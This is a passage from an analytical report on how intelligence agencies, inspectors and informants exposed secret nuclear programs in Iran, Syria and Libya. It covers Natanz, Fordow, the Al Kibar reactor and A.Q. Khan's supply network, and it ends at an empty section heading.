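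Iran said the workshop had made centrifuge parts but had never used uranium. It let inspectors see part of the site in March and the rest in May, but did not allow them to take samples until August, after it had extensively renovated the building. The inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium. In October Iran admitted it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas between 1999 and 2002. It should have reported those tests, so the IAEA had found a clear violation, which it had not done at the unfinished plant in Natanz.

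Some of the particles were highly enriched, which suggested that Iran had already made material close to weapons grade. Iran replied that the contamination had arrived on imported equipment. By 2005 the IAEA had compared the particles with centrifuge parts from Pakistan and concluded that Iran was probably right about most of them. The samples were therefore misleading about what Iran had produced, but they disproved its claims that it had built the machines without foreign help and had never tested them with uranium. Rouhani recalled that Iranian officials had been happy for the inspectors to take samples because they expected the results to clear Iran. Even the technical staff had not fully understood that the machines were contaminated.

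The IAEA was also learning about older work in other ways. In June 2003 it found that Iran had failed to report certain nuclear material and activities (UN News, *Iran fails to report certain nuclear materials and activities*, 2003). When Iran prepared a full declaration that autumn, it discovered that China and Russia had already told the agency about their past dealings with Iran. A student had described one secret test in a dissertation, a copy of which the IAEA had, and a scientist had published a paper on another project in an international journal.

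The student and the scientist had authorized access to secret work and revealed it, but nothing suggests that they meant to inform outsiders, so they count here as unwitting sources, not insiders. Publishing is part of an academic career, and Iran had apparently not stopped its researchers from doing it.

Even with proof, the IAEA's board took more than two years to formally find Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement (Carnegie Endowment, 2012).

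### The weapons documents of 2004

Natanz and Kalaye Electric showed that Iran had secretly been learning to enrich uranium, but not that it wanted a bomb. In 2004 the United States obtained more than a thousand pages of documents, often called the laptop documents, that appeared to show weapons work. They covered tests of high explosives and detonators, a small uranium conversion project and changes to a missile's nose cone to fit what looked like a nuclear warhead. American officials showed the documents to the IAEA in 2005, but Iran called them forgeries.

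Press accounts differ on where the documents came from. Some say a German agent in Iran collected them and his wife carried them out after his arrest. Others trace them to the exile group or to Israel. CIA analysts at first suspected that a third country had fabricated the evidence but later dropped the idea. Inter Press Service complained that the newspaper report of this change gave no reason for it. The public record does not settle whether a recruited agent supplied the documents or someone copied them without the owner's knowledge. A recruited agent would count as an insider if he had authorized access to the work.

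The documents are probably genuine. By 2011 the IAEA had compared them with information from more than ten countries and with its own findings, and it judged the material credible overall. In 2015 it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003. US agencies had similarly judged in 2007 that Iran stopped the work in the fall of 2003. The documents therefore reached the West about a year too late to expose the main project while it was running.

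### Fordow

In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA in a letter that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that the plant, at Fordow, was inside a mountain near Qom. US officials said they had monitored the site for several years before they were confident of its purpose. They believed Iran had declared the plant only because it had learned that they knew about it.

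Fordow was designed for about 3,000 centrifuges, roughly 6 percent of the number planned for Natanz's main halls. These were far too few to fuel a power station, but given enough time they could enrich uranium for a bomb. Images could reveal the tunneling, but Iran has many tunnels, and nothing on the surface would have clearly distinguished this one from an ordinary military shelter. Some other source presumably revealed its purpose. The three governments have not described that source in any detail, so it may have been an insider.

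Olli Heinonen, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department until 2010, said in Israel Hayom's *Israeli airstrike in Iran can buy time, not eliminate the problem* (2021) that "we" had known about Fordow for a few years before he left. That is hard to reconcile with the usual account, in which Western governments briefed the agency only in September 2009. He was speaking more than a decade later and may have been imprecise. If by "we" he meant the IAEA, the agency kept the site secret, as the governments did.

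Iran's letter was a self-declaration, but it deserves little credit for openness. Iran said it had decided in 2007 to build the plant, but the IAEA saw signs in satellite images that construction had resumed in 2006 after an earlier phase. Iran also argued that an earlier rule applied again, under which it had to report new plants only six months before introducing nuclear material. The IAEA replied that Iran had agreed in 2003 to give earlier notice and could not withdraw from that promise unilaterally. The outside world still learned of Fordow before any centrifuges were running there.

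### The archive

In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took a large part of Iran's records on its old weapons project. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented them on television that April. Israel later let Heinonen examine the material, which he described in *What We Have Learned from the Iran Nuclear Archive* as about 50,000 pages and more than 100 discs. This was believed to be only about 20 percent of what the warehouse contained. In his reading, the project, called the AMAD plan, had aimed to manufacture weapons.

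These records count as stolen files, not as an insider's report. Someone may have told Israel which warehouse to enter, but it is not publicly known whether any such person worked for the program. The agents could also have found the warehouse through surveillance.

President Donald Trump had been promising since his first campaign to leave the agreement that limited Iran's nuclear work, so Israel Hayom's *Former senior IAEA official cautions against return to original 2015 nuclear deal* (2021) goes too far in crediting the raid with causing his withdrawal. The raid's effect on the IAEA is easier to trace. The agency had ended its inquiry into past weapons work in December 2015, before the archive emerged. Heinonen explained that the agency has a procedure for verifying information from third parties, which it needs to protect its independence.

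That procedure led inspectors to several places that Iran had never declared. In 2019 they took samples at Turquzabad, a warehouse district in Tehran that Netanyahu had named the year before, and found particles of processed uranium. Iran kept them out of two other locations for months in 2020, and when they got in, they found uranium there too. In May 2025 the IAEA concluded in a report that three undeclared locations had been part of an organized secret program that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran's atomic energy organization dismissed the report as unprofessional and biased, according to the state broadcaster Press TV (2025).

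These samples also bear on the 2004 documents. The archive describes the same project as those documents, but if Israel supplied both, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The uranium particles are better evidence because the inspectors collected them themselves at sites under Iranian control.

### How long detection took

The enrichment program as a whole dates from about 1987, going by the earliest date Rouhani gave. The first tip came about 14 years later, in 2001, when the United States and perhaps Israel knew of Natanz. The exiles went public after about 15 years, and the visit, the samples and Iran's admissions confirmed the program in 2003, after about 16. Western governments had suspected Iran's intentions well before 2001, but the public record does not connect those suspicions to a particular hidden site.

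The lags for individual sites are much shorter, because Iran built most of them late in the program.

| What came out | Main source | State of the site or work | Lag | Insider's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | US images and purchasing data, then exiles | Under construction | About 1 year from the start of construction to the first tip, 2 to public disclosure | Unknown; Rouhani blamed one or two employees |
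| Arak heavy water plant | The same | Under construction | About 5 years from the start of construction to the first tip, 6 to public disclosure | Unknown |
| Kalaye Electric | Exiles' lead, then dust samples | Renovated after the work had ended | About 3 years from the first uranium test to the exiles' lead, 4 to confirmation | Unknown |
| Weapons documents | Files of disputed origin | Main project stopped in 2003 | Roughly 4 years from the late 1990s or early 2000s | Unknown |
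| Fordow | Western intelligence | Under construction | About 3 years from 2006 to public disclosure | Unknown |
| Archive and related sites | Stolen files, then dust samples | Weapons project stopped about 15 years earlier | Roughly 18 years from the start of the project | Unwitting, as far as is known |

No willing insider has been publicly confirmed in any of these cases, though nearly all of them could have involved one. Intelligence agencies have good reason to hide a living source, and Iran executes people it convicts of spying.

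### What outsiders can see since June 2025

In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites, including Natanz and Fordow. Until then, inspectors had regularly measured Iran's enriched uranium. Afterwards Iran restricted their work. Later that year the inspectors returned to some undamaged facilities, but not to the bombed enrichment plants.

The greatest uncertainty was over the uranium Iran had enriched to 60 percent. Heinonen told Iran International soon after the strikes that about 400 kilograms were unaccounted for, enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. That much material contains about 240 kilograms of uranium-235, which could yield at most 267 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. The IAEA's figure for a first bomb is 25 kilograms. Iran had stored the uranium in containers small enough to fit in the trunk of a car.

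In October 2025 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said inspectors lacked full access but had seen nothing in satellite images to suggest that Iran had stepped up its production of enriched uranium. That is useful but limited reassurance. Satellites can show digging, new roads and trucks at a tunnel entrance, but not what is in the trucks, and they could easily miss a small centrifuge plant.

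A second war began on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* reports that Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, testified on March 18 that Iran had not resumed enriching uranium. This was an intelligence judgment rather than an inspector's measurement, and even if correct, it would not establish where the existing uranium was. In April, as ceasefire talks approached, the defense secretary insisted that Iran's nuclear program would still be dismantled, while Trump suggested that bombing had already destroyed it.

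Good information may also fail to reach decision-makers. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* found that Steve Witkoff, a U.S. negotiator before the war, mischaracterized Iran's program and its bargaining positions. This probably contributed to Trump's belief that the talks were going nowhere.

Without regular inspections, outsiders depend mainly on satellites, intercepted communications, Iran's own statements and whatever human sources foreign governments have. Israel killed several nuclear scientists in their homes in June 2025, so it evidently knew a great deal about the people in the program, but that does not mean it had a source who knew where the uranium was. Full access would let inspectors take measurements again, but they would still have to work out what had happened while they were away. Analysts could find the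 vast excavation at Natanz in satellite images, but a few carloads of uranium could be in almost any building. The surest way to find the uranium may be through somebody who helped to move it.

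## Syria's secret reactor: satellite images explained by stolen photographs

American analysts found Syria's secret reactor in satellite images by about 2006, but they did not know it was a reactor. They saw a large, plain building in the desert near the Euphrates, and US intelligence labeled it an "enigma facility", according to a study by the Institute for Science and International Security that Ogle Earth (2008) quotes. In the spring of 2007 the analysts received photographs of the inside, reportedly from Israel, which showed that the building was a reactor. Israel bombed it on September 6.

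### How Syria disguised the reactor

The reactor was at Al Kibar, in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor. It closely resembled the one at Yongbyon, where North Korea makes plutonium for its bombs. Graphite, like heavy water, lets a reactor of this type run on natural uranium, and carbon dioxide gas cools it. NTI's *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)* gives the Yongbyon reactor's output as 25 megawatts, and US officials thought Syria's was about the same size. By the National Academies' figures, a reactor that size would make roughly enough plutonium each year for a country's first bomb.

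The fullest official account is the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), which unnamed intelligence officials gave to reporters that April. They said senior North Koreans from Yongbyon had visited Syria several times before construction began in about 2001.

The reactor at Yongbyon has a distinctive outline, a tall stack and a cooling tower. Syrian engineers hid or avoided all of these. They lowered the floor so that the roof looked too low for a reactor, and put much of the equipment in underground chambers. Once the main hall was finished, they added thin outer walls and a light false roof that made it look like a plain box. The site needed no cooling tower because pumps would bring water from the Euphrates up a canyon to a buried tank, and a second pipe would return the hot water to the river. According to the Institute's study, as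 summarized in *Extensive Camouflage Dupes Experts* (2008), the power lines apparently ran through trenches, and air entered through wall openings not visible in satellite images.

James Acton, a physicist who works on nuclear policy, had been telling people that if the building was a reactor, it could not be close to completion because it had no stack. He admitted in *Syria's Short Stack* (2008) that he had been wrong. US experts thought Syria could have pushed a small stack through the false roof after the reactor started.

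Syria also limited what people knew about the reactor, so few Syrians were in a position to expose it. Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026) quotes a former director at the state's military research center, who said that staff went to the site for specific technical jobs and learned nothing outside their own fields. The magazine also retells the Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman's account of Mohammed Suleiman, the general who ran the project, who distrusted electronic communications and sent his messages in wax-sealed envelopes by trusted motorcycle couriers. Even senior commanders did not know about the reactor.

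### What US intelligence knew before 2007

US agencies got their first clues in 2001, when they received information about contacts between North Korean nuclear organizations and senior Syrian officials. This helped them understand older reports, from which they concluded that the cooperation had probably begun as early as 1997. By 2003 they judged that it was probably nuclear, because of who was involved, but they did not know what the two countries were building or where.

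In 2005 analysts received indications of a joint project somewhere in Deir ez-Zor. They searched satellite images of the region and found the building. The only good older images showed its exterior already complete, so analysts had missed the period when its shape would have identified it as a reactor. They could also see no large power supply, ventilation or cooling system of the kind a reactor needs. The usual signs of plutonium production, heat and krypton-85, would have appeared only after the reactor had started.

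Jeffrey Lewis, who had disputed the Iranian exiles' claim to have discovered Natanz, raised a different possibility in Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008). He wondered whether North Korea's involvement had compromised the project's secrecy, and whether Syria could have found the same help less conspicuously elsewhere. The order of the clues supports him, since the Americans noticed the North Koreans years before they noticed the building.

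### How Israel got the photographs

US officials would say only that they had "acquired" the photographs. Most other accounts come from Israelis or writers with Israeli sources, and these accounts conflict. Al Majalla describes three different versions.

| Source | How Israel obtained the material | When |
|---|---|---|
| David Makovsky, *The New Yorker*, 2012 | Agents entered the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, and copied files from his computer while he was at an IAEA meeting | Early March 2007 |
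| Michael Bar-Zohar and Nissim Mishal, a book on the Mossad, 2012 | Agents entered a senior Syrian official's London hotel room and put spying software on his laptop | July 2007 |
| Amos Yadlin, former head of Israeli military intelligence, interview, 2026 | "An operation with a Syrian scientist" | After 2006 |

Makovsky's version fits the other dates best. Meir Dagan, the head of the Mossad, briefed Prime Minister Ehud Olmert on the material on March 8, and the Americans had photographs that spring. A July operation would have been too late to supply them, though the book may have the wrong date or describe a separate theft. According to the book, the laptop also held a picture of Othman with a senior North Korean nuclear official. The Americans showed such a picture at their 2008 briefing, but this is weak corroboration because the book could have taken the detail from that briefing.

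If either computer story is right, the photographs are human intelligence but did not come from an insider. Somebody with access to the site took them over time, perhaps to record construction, and an official kept copies. Neither the photographer nor the official is known to have meant them for outsiders.

Yadlin's reference to an operation "with" a scientist is ambiguous. It could mean that Othman cooperated, which would make him a recruited agent and therefore an insider. It could equally be a loose description of the burglary, since Othman was a physicist. This report counts the photographs as stolen files because Makovsky's specific account is stronger evidence than one ambiguous remark nineteen years later. The unknown source of the 2005 indications is a bigger gap. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, said in a September 2008 speech that his analysts had used many kinds of intelligence,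 including human sources. One of those sources may have supplied the first tip.

Forged photographs could have started a war, and the agencies had recently been humiliated over Curveball's false reports. This time analysts compared dozens of photographs with the satellite images and found that the windows, doors and holes in the walls matched. One photograph showed a duct running from inside the building to a window visible from space. Hayden said they also tested other explanations, including a conventional power station and a water treatment plant, but none fitted.

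### The airstrike and what came out afterwards

Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush preferred to expose it and apply diplomatic pressure, backed by the threat of force. Olmert thought this would not be enough, and Israel attacked alone.

Syria then destroyed most of the remaining evidence. Crews worked at night or under tarpaulins, blew up what was left of the building on October 10, buried the debris and put up a new metal building on top. The demolition briefly uncovered the heavy concrete structures inside, which matched the photographs.

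In October, newspapers citing unnamed officials reported that Israel had hit a partly built reactor. The same month, Albright and Brannan (2007), in *Suspect Reactor Construction Site in Eastern Syria*, identified the probable target in a commercial satellite image taken before the raid. Syria denied building anything nuclear, and President Bashar al-Assad called the target an unused military building.

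The US government did not publish its evidence until April 24, 2008. Officials said they had feared that earlier disclosure would push Syria to retaliate against Israel. They also hoped the disclosure would help them in negotiations over North Korea's nuclear program.

### Uranium particles and a hidden fuel store

The delay meant that IAEA inspectors never saw the building. Samples they took at the site in 2008 contained chemically processed natural uranium. Syria said the uranium came from Israeli missiles. The agency replied that its composition did not fit that explanation, but Othman, who represented Syria in public, rejected the agency's conclusion. The particles were suspicious, but they did not prove that the building had been a reactor, especially since the Americans believed that Israel had struck before any fuel was loaded.

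In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. Its board found that Syria had breached its obligations and reported the country to the UN Security Council. The agency also wanted to visit three other places it thought were connected with the reactor, but Syria refused for years. Inspectors took samples at all three in 2024, while Assad was still in power. At one they found processed uranium, including particles consistent with an early step in making fuel, according to Arms Control Today (2025).

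Assad fell that December. The new government, which is also helping to dispose of his chemical weapons, gave inspectors much wider access. On July 17, 2026, it told the IAEA about a site Syria had never declared. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said inspectors had to "tear down walls" and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the material inside (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). They found about 73 metric tons of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods.

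Foreign intelligence services had probably found the store before the new government declared it in its letter. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Israel had been closely watching a place called Site 99 for two years, and that Syrian officials said they had not known about the nuclear material there until the Americans raised it. The Algemeiner's *Turning a Page on Syria's Proliferation Past* cautioned that Site 99 might not be the place the inspectors visited. If it was, the intelligence services knew where the store was but not exactly what it held. A US official had told Axios that Site 99 contained yellowcake, a powder made from uranium ore, and "leftovers" from the reactor project, but did not mention tons of finished fuel.

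Excavation at Al Kibar itself exposed cooling equipment that the IAEA called "consistent with that of a nuclear reactor" (Associated Press, *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour*, 2026). The agency's September 2026 report also listed the reactor and a fuel plant among the facilities Syria should have declared. On September 9 the IAEA's board declared Syria no longer in breach (Murphy, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*, 2026). The Institute for Science and International Security complained that important questions remained about North Korea's role and Syria's plans to extract plutonium.

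### How much time the discovery left

In 2008 US officials said that Syria had finished the outside of the pump house and pipeline in early August 2007, a month before the raid. As far as they could see from above, nothing remained to be built. They thought the reactor could have started at any time, but that weeks or months of testing would more likely have come first.

Press reports in October 2007 described the reactor as years from completion, but later evidence suggests it was closer than that. Grossi said in September 2026 that it "was almost completed" (Zappei and Colborne, 2026, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*). When reporters asked the officials in 2008 where Syria would get its fuel, nobody could say. The fuel rods provide an answer, though it is still not known whether they existed before the raid.

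The photographs therefore gave Israel about six months to decide what to do, and the airstrike came perhaps a few weeks or months before the reactor would have started. A Syrian bomb was further off, because the reactor would have had to run for about a year to make enough plutonium, and Syria would then have needed a plant to extract it and a working weapon design.

| Stage | Event | Years from 2001 |
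|---|---|---|
| First tip, early reading | US judgment that the North Korean contacts were probably nuclear, 2003 | About 2 |
| First tip, late reading | Indications of a project in Deir ez-Zor, 2005 | About 4 |
| Confirmation | Photographs of the interior, spring 2007 | About 6 |
| Public disclosure | Press reports in October 2007, official briefing in April 2008 | About 6.5 to 7 |

The later date is the better choice for the first tip, because it led analysts to the building.

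### Would satellite images have been enough?

Hayden thought the agencies would soon have identified the reactor without the photographs. His analysts already considered the building suspicious, and he said there would have been "little doubt" once Syria laid pipes for a massive cooling system in the spring of 2007. Lewis distrusted the speech because it flattered the CIA so much. William Tobey, a former National Security Council official, said that human intelligence alone had led to the discovery, according to Law in Action's *Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, a reprint of a 2015 *Economist* article. If he meant the discovery of the building, his claim goes too far, because analysts had found it in images, though a human source may have told them where to look.

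Albright and Brannan's work gives some idea of what satellite images could establish. Their picture was taken on August 10, 2007, after Syria had finished the pump house, and when they studied it they knew that Israel had recently bombed something in the area. They noticed the pump house and guessed its purpose, but wrote only that the building "may house a reactor". Other experts, including Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, doubted even that.

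US analysts knew much more about the North Koreans, so they would probably have reached a firmer conclusion than Albright and Brannan did. But they would have drawn it from images and other intelligence together, perhaps in the summer instead of the spring. The reactor was almost ready by August, so a delay of a few months could have used up most of the time available. Olmert would also have had to decide on weaker evidence whether to bomb another country.

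The officials at the 2008 briefing rated their confidence in four judgments:

| Judgment | Confidence at the time of the airstrike |
|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High |
| North Korea and Syria were cooperating on nuclear work | High |
| North Korea was helping to build this reactor | Medium, and higher afterwards |
| The plutonium was for weapons | Low |

The officials gave these ratings after the photographs arrived, and did not say what the ratings would have been without the photographs. Kelley (2015) misreported one of them in *Water supply to the Syrian bombed site*, writing that US intelligence had only "low confidence" that the building was a reactor. That rating was for the judgment that the reactor was meant for weapons. The officials believed it was, because they could think of no other sensible use for it, but they called their confidence low because they had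 found no weapon design work and no plant for extracting plutonium.

The photographs showed a reactor but not what Syria planned to do with its plutonium. The IAEA's 2026 report partly fills that gap by linking one of the three related sites to "planned reprocessing activities". Grossi said that this type of reactor was very efficient at making material for weapons, but added that "intentions cannot be judged".

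## Libya: an infiltrated supply network, a seized cargo and a confession

Libya relied on foreigners even more than Syria, whose one secret partner was North Korea. Libya ordered an entire uranium enrichment plant from a smuggling ring with suppliers in 13 countries. US and British intelligence infiltrated the ring, and in October 2003 they had a ship stopped on its way to Libya with centrifuge parts on board. Eleven weeks later Libya announced that it was giving up its nuclear weapons program.

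### What Libya ordered from A.Q. Khan

Khan had built up Pakistan's enrichment work since the 1970s with European centrifuge designs, and he later sold the same technology abroad. A Dubai businessman, Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, passed customers' orders on to workshops and middlemen. In *Closing the Tinners’ Swiss Criminal Case*, Albright and Rietz put the ring at more than 50 key people. They think Khan sold to Libya without his government's authority, and they doubt his later claim that he was following orders.

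Libya was a hesitant customer at first. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) reports that Khan offered centrifuge technology to a senior Libyan official in January 1984. The official turned it down because he thought the project required more money and skill than Libya had. Between 1989 and 1991, Libya paid Khan for information on an early type of centrifuge and decided it had overpaid. It went back to him in 1995, and in 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more.

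After receiving two centrifuges of a more advanced design in September 2000, Libya ordered 5,000 of them, then 10,000 (enough for roughly ten bombs a year), together with the piping, vacuum equipment and drive systems to run them. The ring also supplied a precision machine shop, about 2 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride (the gas that centrifuges spin) and, in late 2001 or early 2002, documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association reported that US and British officials had traced the 2001 gas shipment to Pakistan, while the IAEA had uncorroborated information that North Korea might have supplied nuclear material.

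Safeguards did not reveal any of this. Libya's safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect in 1980 and covered a Soviet-built research reactor at Tajura. Between 1984 and 1990, Libya irradiated several dozen small uranium samples in that reactor and extracted a little plutonium without telling the agency, much as Iraq did at Tuwaitha.

### Why suppliers were the weak point

The Soviet Union could spy on the staff of its germ laboratories and keep them from traveling, but Libya had no such control over a Swiss engineer in Malaysia or a metal dealer in Singapore. Its suppliers worked for money, so a foreign intelligence agency could outbid Libya. They were also breaking their own countries' laws, so an agency could threaten them.

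The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS) obtained hundreds of documents from the Singapore dealer that had sold the ring aluminum for the centrifuges. ISIS's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010) describes communication between buyers and sellers as relatively open.

The ring used cover names and false cargo labels, and it did not tell everyone who the customer was. The Malaysian company that made many of the parts said it did not know they were for Libya or for nuclear work. Tahir told investigators that all his contractors knew about Libya, but he had an interest in sharing the blame. One contractor said he began to suspect that Libya was the customer when an electrician on a training course carelessly mentioned living there.

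Alex Bollfrass, who compared Cold War intelligence estimates with what countries were really doing, wrote in Good Authority that agencies are usually less accurate about programs that import heavily. British and American intelligence were watching Khan when he began as a buyer, and they still underestimated Pakistan's progress. An aluminum tube on an invoice could be for almost anything, and the record becomes useful once somebody explains what the tube is for and where it is going. Suppliers who talk therefore matter more for exposing a program than the trade itself.

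### Urs Tinner and his family

The best-known informant in the ring is Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer. His father, Friedrich, had known Khan since the 1970s. Urs trained technicians in Dubai, scanned centrifuge drawings and then oversaw production of parts at Scomi Precision Engineering in Malaysia. His brother, Marco, handled the family's paperwork and payments.

All three eventually worked for the CIA, but accounts differ on when they started. Dawn's *Swiss family used to thwart N supplies says NYT* summarizes a New York Times report, based on unnamed officials, that the agency recruited Urs in 2000 and paid the family $10 million over four years. At the family's trial in 2012, Friedrich said he had made the first contact himself, and his answers suggested a start in 2003. The family's $1 million contract with a CIA front company is dated June 18, 2003. According to a Swiss parliamentary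 report described by Swissinfo, six CIA agents came to Marco three days later with what they called a search warrant and persuaded him to cooperate.

Formal cooperation more likely began on the later date. Urs had a reason to claim the earlier date, because it would have turned years of crime into years of undercover work, yet he did not contradict his father in court. ISIS also notes that in March 2002 he was still making sure the aluminum was good enough for centrifuges, although he later said he had falsified some parts. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since an agent would also have had to do the job properly to keep it. Urs may have been an occasional, reluctant source before 2003.

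In November 2007 the Swiss government ordered the destruction of everything investigators had seized from the Tinner family, including plans for nuclear weapons. The United States had been pressing Switzerland to hand over the files or destroy them. Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation's *Fall Tinner* (2009), a report by the Swiss parliament's oversight committee, judged the order disproportionate. Prosecutors rebuilt their case from copies, but the files on the family's work for the CIA were gone. Bundesstrafgericht's *Urteil vom 25. September 2012* (2012), the ruling of Switzerland's federal criminal court, therefore left open whether the family had helped to expose Libya's program or had sabotaged it.

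The judges were less uncertain about motives, and concluded that the Tinners had cooperated mainly because they feared the consequences of refusing and wanted money while Tahir was slow to pay them. The court was not convinced by their explanations for not going to the authorities years earlier. Friedrich said he had become suspicious in 2002 or perhaps somewhat before, but in December 2000 he had digitized a diagram of 5,832 linked centrifuges for enriching uranium to 90 percent.

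Paid informants can also withhold information. According to ISIS (2008), the Tinners apparently never told the CIA about the nuclear weapon designs on their computers.

Urs Tinner counts as an insider here because he worked directly with the program's designs, parts and trainees, even though he had no dealings with the Libyan government.

### What the agencies knew about Libya

Former CIA director George Tenet wrote in his memoir, as quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2008), that the agency gained access to Khan's network from the late 1990s through "a series of daring operations over several years". According to Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence, British analysts had noted by April 2000 that the network was supplying enrichment equipment to at least one customer in the Middle East, thought to be Libya. By mid-2002 they considered the network central to Libya's nuclear weapons effort.

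The Tinners probably did not supply that first tip. Marco wrote in prison that the Americans had confirmed to him that the customer was Libya. Urs told German investigators that he learned this for certain from Tahir only shortly before the ship was stopped. Both had reason to play down what they knew, but unless the CIA had recruited Urs by the spring of 2000, the first tip about Libya came from another source.

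The first tip about Libya most likely came from an agent among the suppliers, who may well have been another person in the ring. Tenet spoke of penetrating the network, which suggests human sources, though intercepted calls could have contributed. Neither government has identified its source, so the agent's identity remains unknown.

### The events of 2003

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-March | Libyan envoys approach British intelligence about giving up banned weapons, days before the invasion of Iraq |
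| June | The Tinners sign their contract with the CIA front company |
| August | Five containers of centrifuge parts leave Malaysia for Dubai |
| September 12 | The UN Security Council lifts its sanctions on Libya |
| October 3 | The German-owned ship BBC China is stopped on its way from Dubai to Libya |
| Second half of October | US and British experts visit Libya for the first time |
| Early December | The experts return |
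| December 19 | Libya announces that it is giving up its nuclear, chemical and other banned weapons programs |

Dawn reported that Urs Tinner says he told the CIA about the shipment. The claim is plausible because he worked at the factory that made the parts. A press account reposted as OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation* says the CIA had penetrated the factory and that spy satellites then followed the cargo to Dubai, where handlers relabeled it "used machinery" and moved it onto the BBC China. According to Arms Control Wonk (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind wrote that the CIA timed the seizure to coincide with Tinner's departure from Malaysia, when he took his personnel file and a hard disk of technical drawings with him.

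The satellites could follow the containers because somebody had told the agency which ones to watch. At the Italian port of Taranto, officials removed most of the centrifuge parts but missed some, which went on to Libya. The Swiss judges wrote that the cargo could have been used in 2,208 centrifuges. IAEA staff who examined a sample of it in 2004 found almost enough parts to build 200 centrifuges of the older type and only a few parts for the advanced type. Either quantity showed that somebody was sending centrifuge equipment to Libya, which had declared no enrichment plant.

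### Why Libya confessed

PBS (2004) reported that Tenet credited US intelligence with Libya's decision to cooperate. The Swiss judges wrote that the seizure had prompted it. Bush administration officials also credited the war in Iraq, which had shown what could happen to a ruler suspected of hiding weapons. Others familiar with the diplomacy stressed the long effort to end Libya's isolation. The UN had suspended its sanctions in 1999, after Libya handed over two suspects in the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, but American sanctions remained. Martin Indyk, a US official who took part in secret talks with the Libyans in 1999, later wrote that they had offered even then to give up their chemical weapons.

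Libya approached Britain almost seven months before the seizure, so the seizure cannot explain the approach. The threat of war fits the timing better, because by mid-March the invasion of Iraq was clearly coming, and Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, may have wanted to settle before he became the next target. But Libya's 1999 offer shows that it was interested in a bargain long before anyone was preparing to invade Iraq. The capture of Saddam Hussein, which some people also cite, came on December 13, after the experts' second visit had begun, so it could at most have hastened the announcement.

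The talks do not easily explain why Libya confessed to its nuclear program. Libya placed its largest centrifuge order after the UN suspended sanctions, and the advanced parts began arriving in quantity in December 2002. More parts were at sea six months after Libya approached Britain, and another consignment of plant equipment was being prepared in South Africa. Gaddafi may have been keeping the program as a bargaining chip or in case the talks failed. It is also possible that the officials buying centrifuges did not know about the talks.

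The British and Americans had been talking to Libya since March, but their experts were let in only about two weeks after the ship was stopped. By most accounts the Libyans were guarded about nuclear work on that visit and much more open in December. Intel Today's *Dr A. Q. Khan* (2016) quotes the journalist Judith Miller, who wrote that a US intelligence official told the Libyans what was in the containers. After that, they could no longer hope to trade away their chemical weapons while keeping quiet about the centrifuges. Miller also gave the secret talks part of the credit.

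Sanctions probably explain why Libya wanted a deal, and the approaching war may explain why it acted in March. The seizure probably led Libya to include its whole nuclear program in the deal. Nobody outside Gaddafi's circle can show what he would have admitted without the seizure, but the cargo was still on its way to him in October, which suggests he had not firmly decided to stop.

### What the confession left out

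Libya briefed the IAEA on December 20, a day after its public announcement, and then let inspectors go wherever they asked. On March 10, 2004, the agency's board found Libya in breach of its safeguards agreement. The board reported the breach to the Security Council "for information purposes only" and commended Libya for correcting it, according to a letter circulated by the UN Security Council (2004). The process took less than three months, compared with more than two years for Iran.

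Libya cooperated with inspectors but did not tell them everything. An employee and a former employee of a company that had acted as a go-between for Libya told the IAEA about attempts to buy designs for a heavy water plant and other nuclear facilities. Libya had left these attempts out of the history it gave inspectors in December 2003 and acknowledged them only when asked. The IAEA eventually concluded that Libya's account was consistent with its findings, but said it could not fully reconstruct some parts of the program. Libya also did not disclose some chemical shells, which became known after Gaddafi fell in 2011.

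### How little Libya had built

Despite its spending, Libya never enriched any uranium. It had successfully tested a single centrifuge by October 2000 and then started assembling three cascades (groups of linked centrifuges) of 9, 19 and 64 machines. None was complete in April 2002, when Libya moved the equipment for security reasons. The parts it received for the advanced centrifuges included no rotors, the parts that spin.

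Libya was also short of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. Two tonnes of it contain about 1.35 tonnes of uranium. If all of that was natural uranium, the National Academies' figures imply that it would have yielded a little over 5 kilograms at 90 percent enrichment, about a fifth of what the IAEA considers enough for a first bomb. Libya had bought more than 2,200 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate from Niger around 1980, but it had no working plant to convert the concentrate into hexafluoride. A conversion plant it acquired in 1986 never operated and was not designed to make the gas.

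The IAEA found no sign that Libya had done any work based on the weapon documents, and judged that it lacked the ability to design or make the components. Libya would therefore have needed many more years to build a bomb unless the supply network had delivered much more, including people who could run the plant.

### How long detection took

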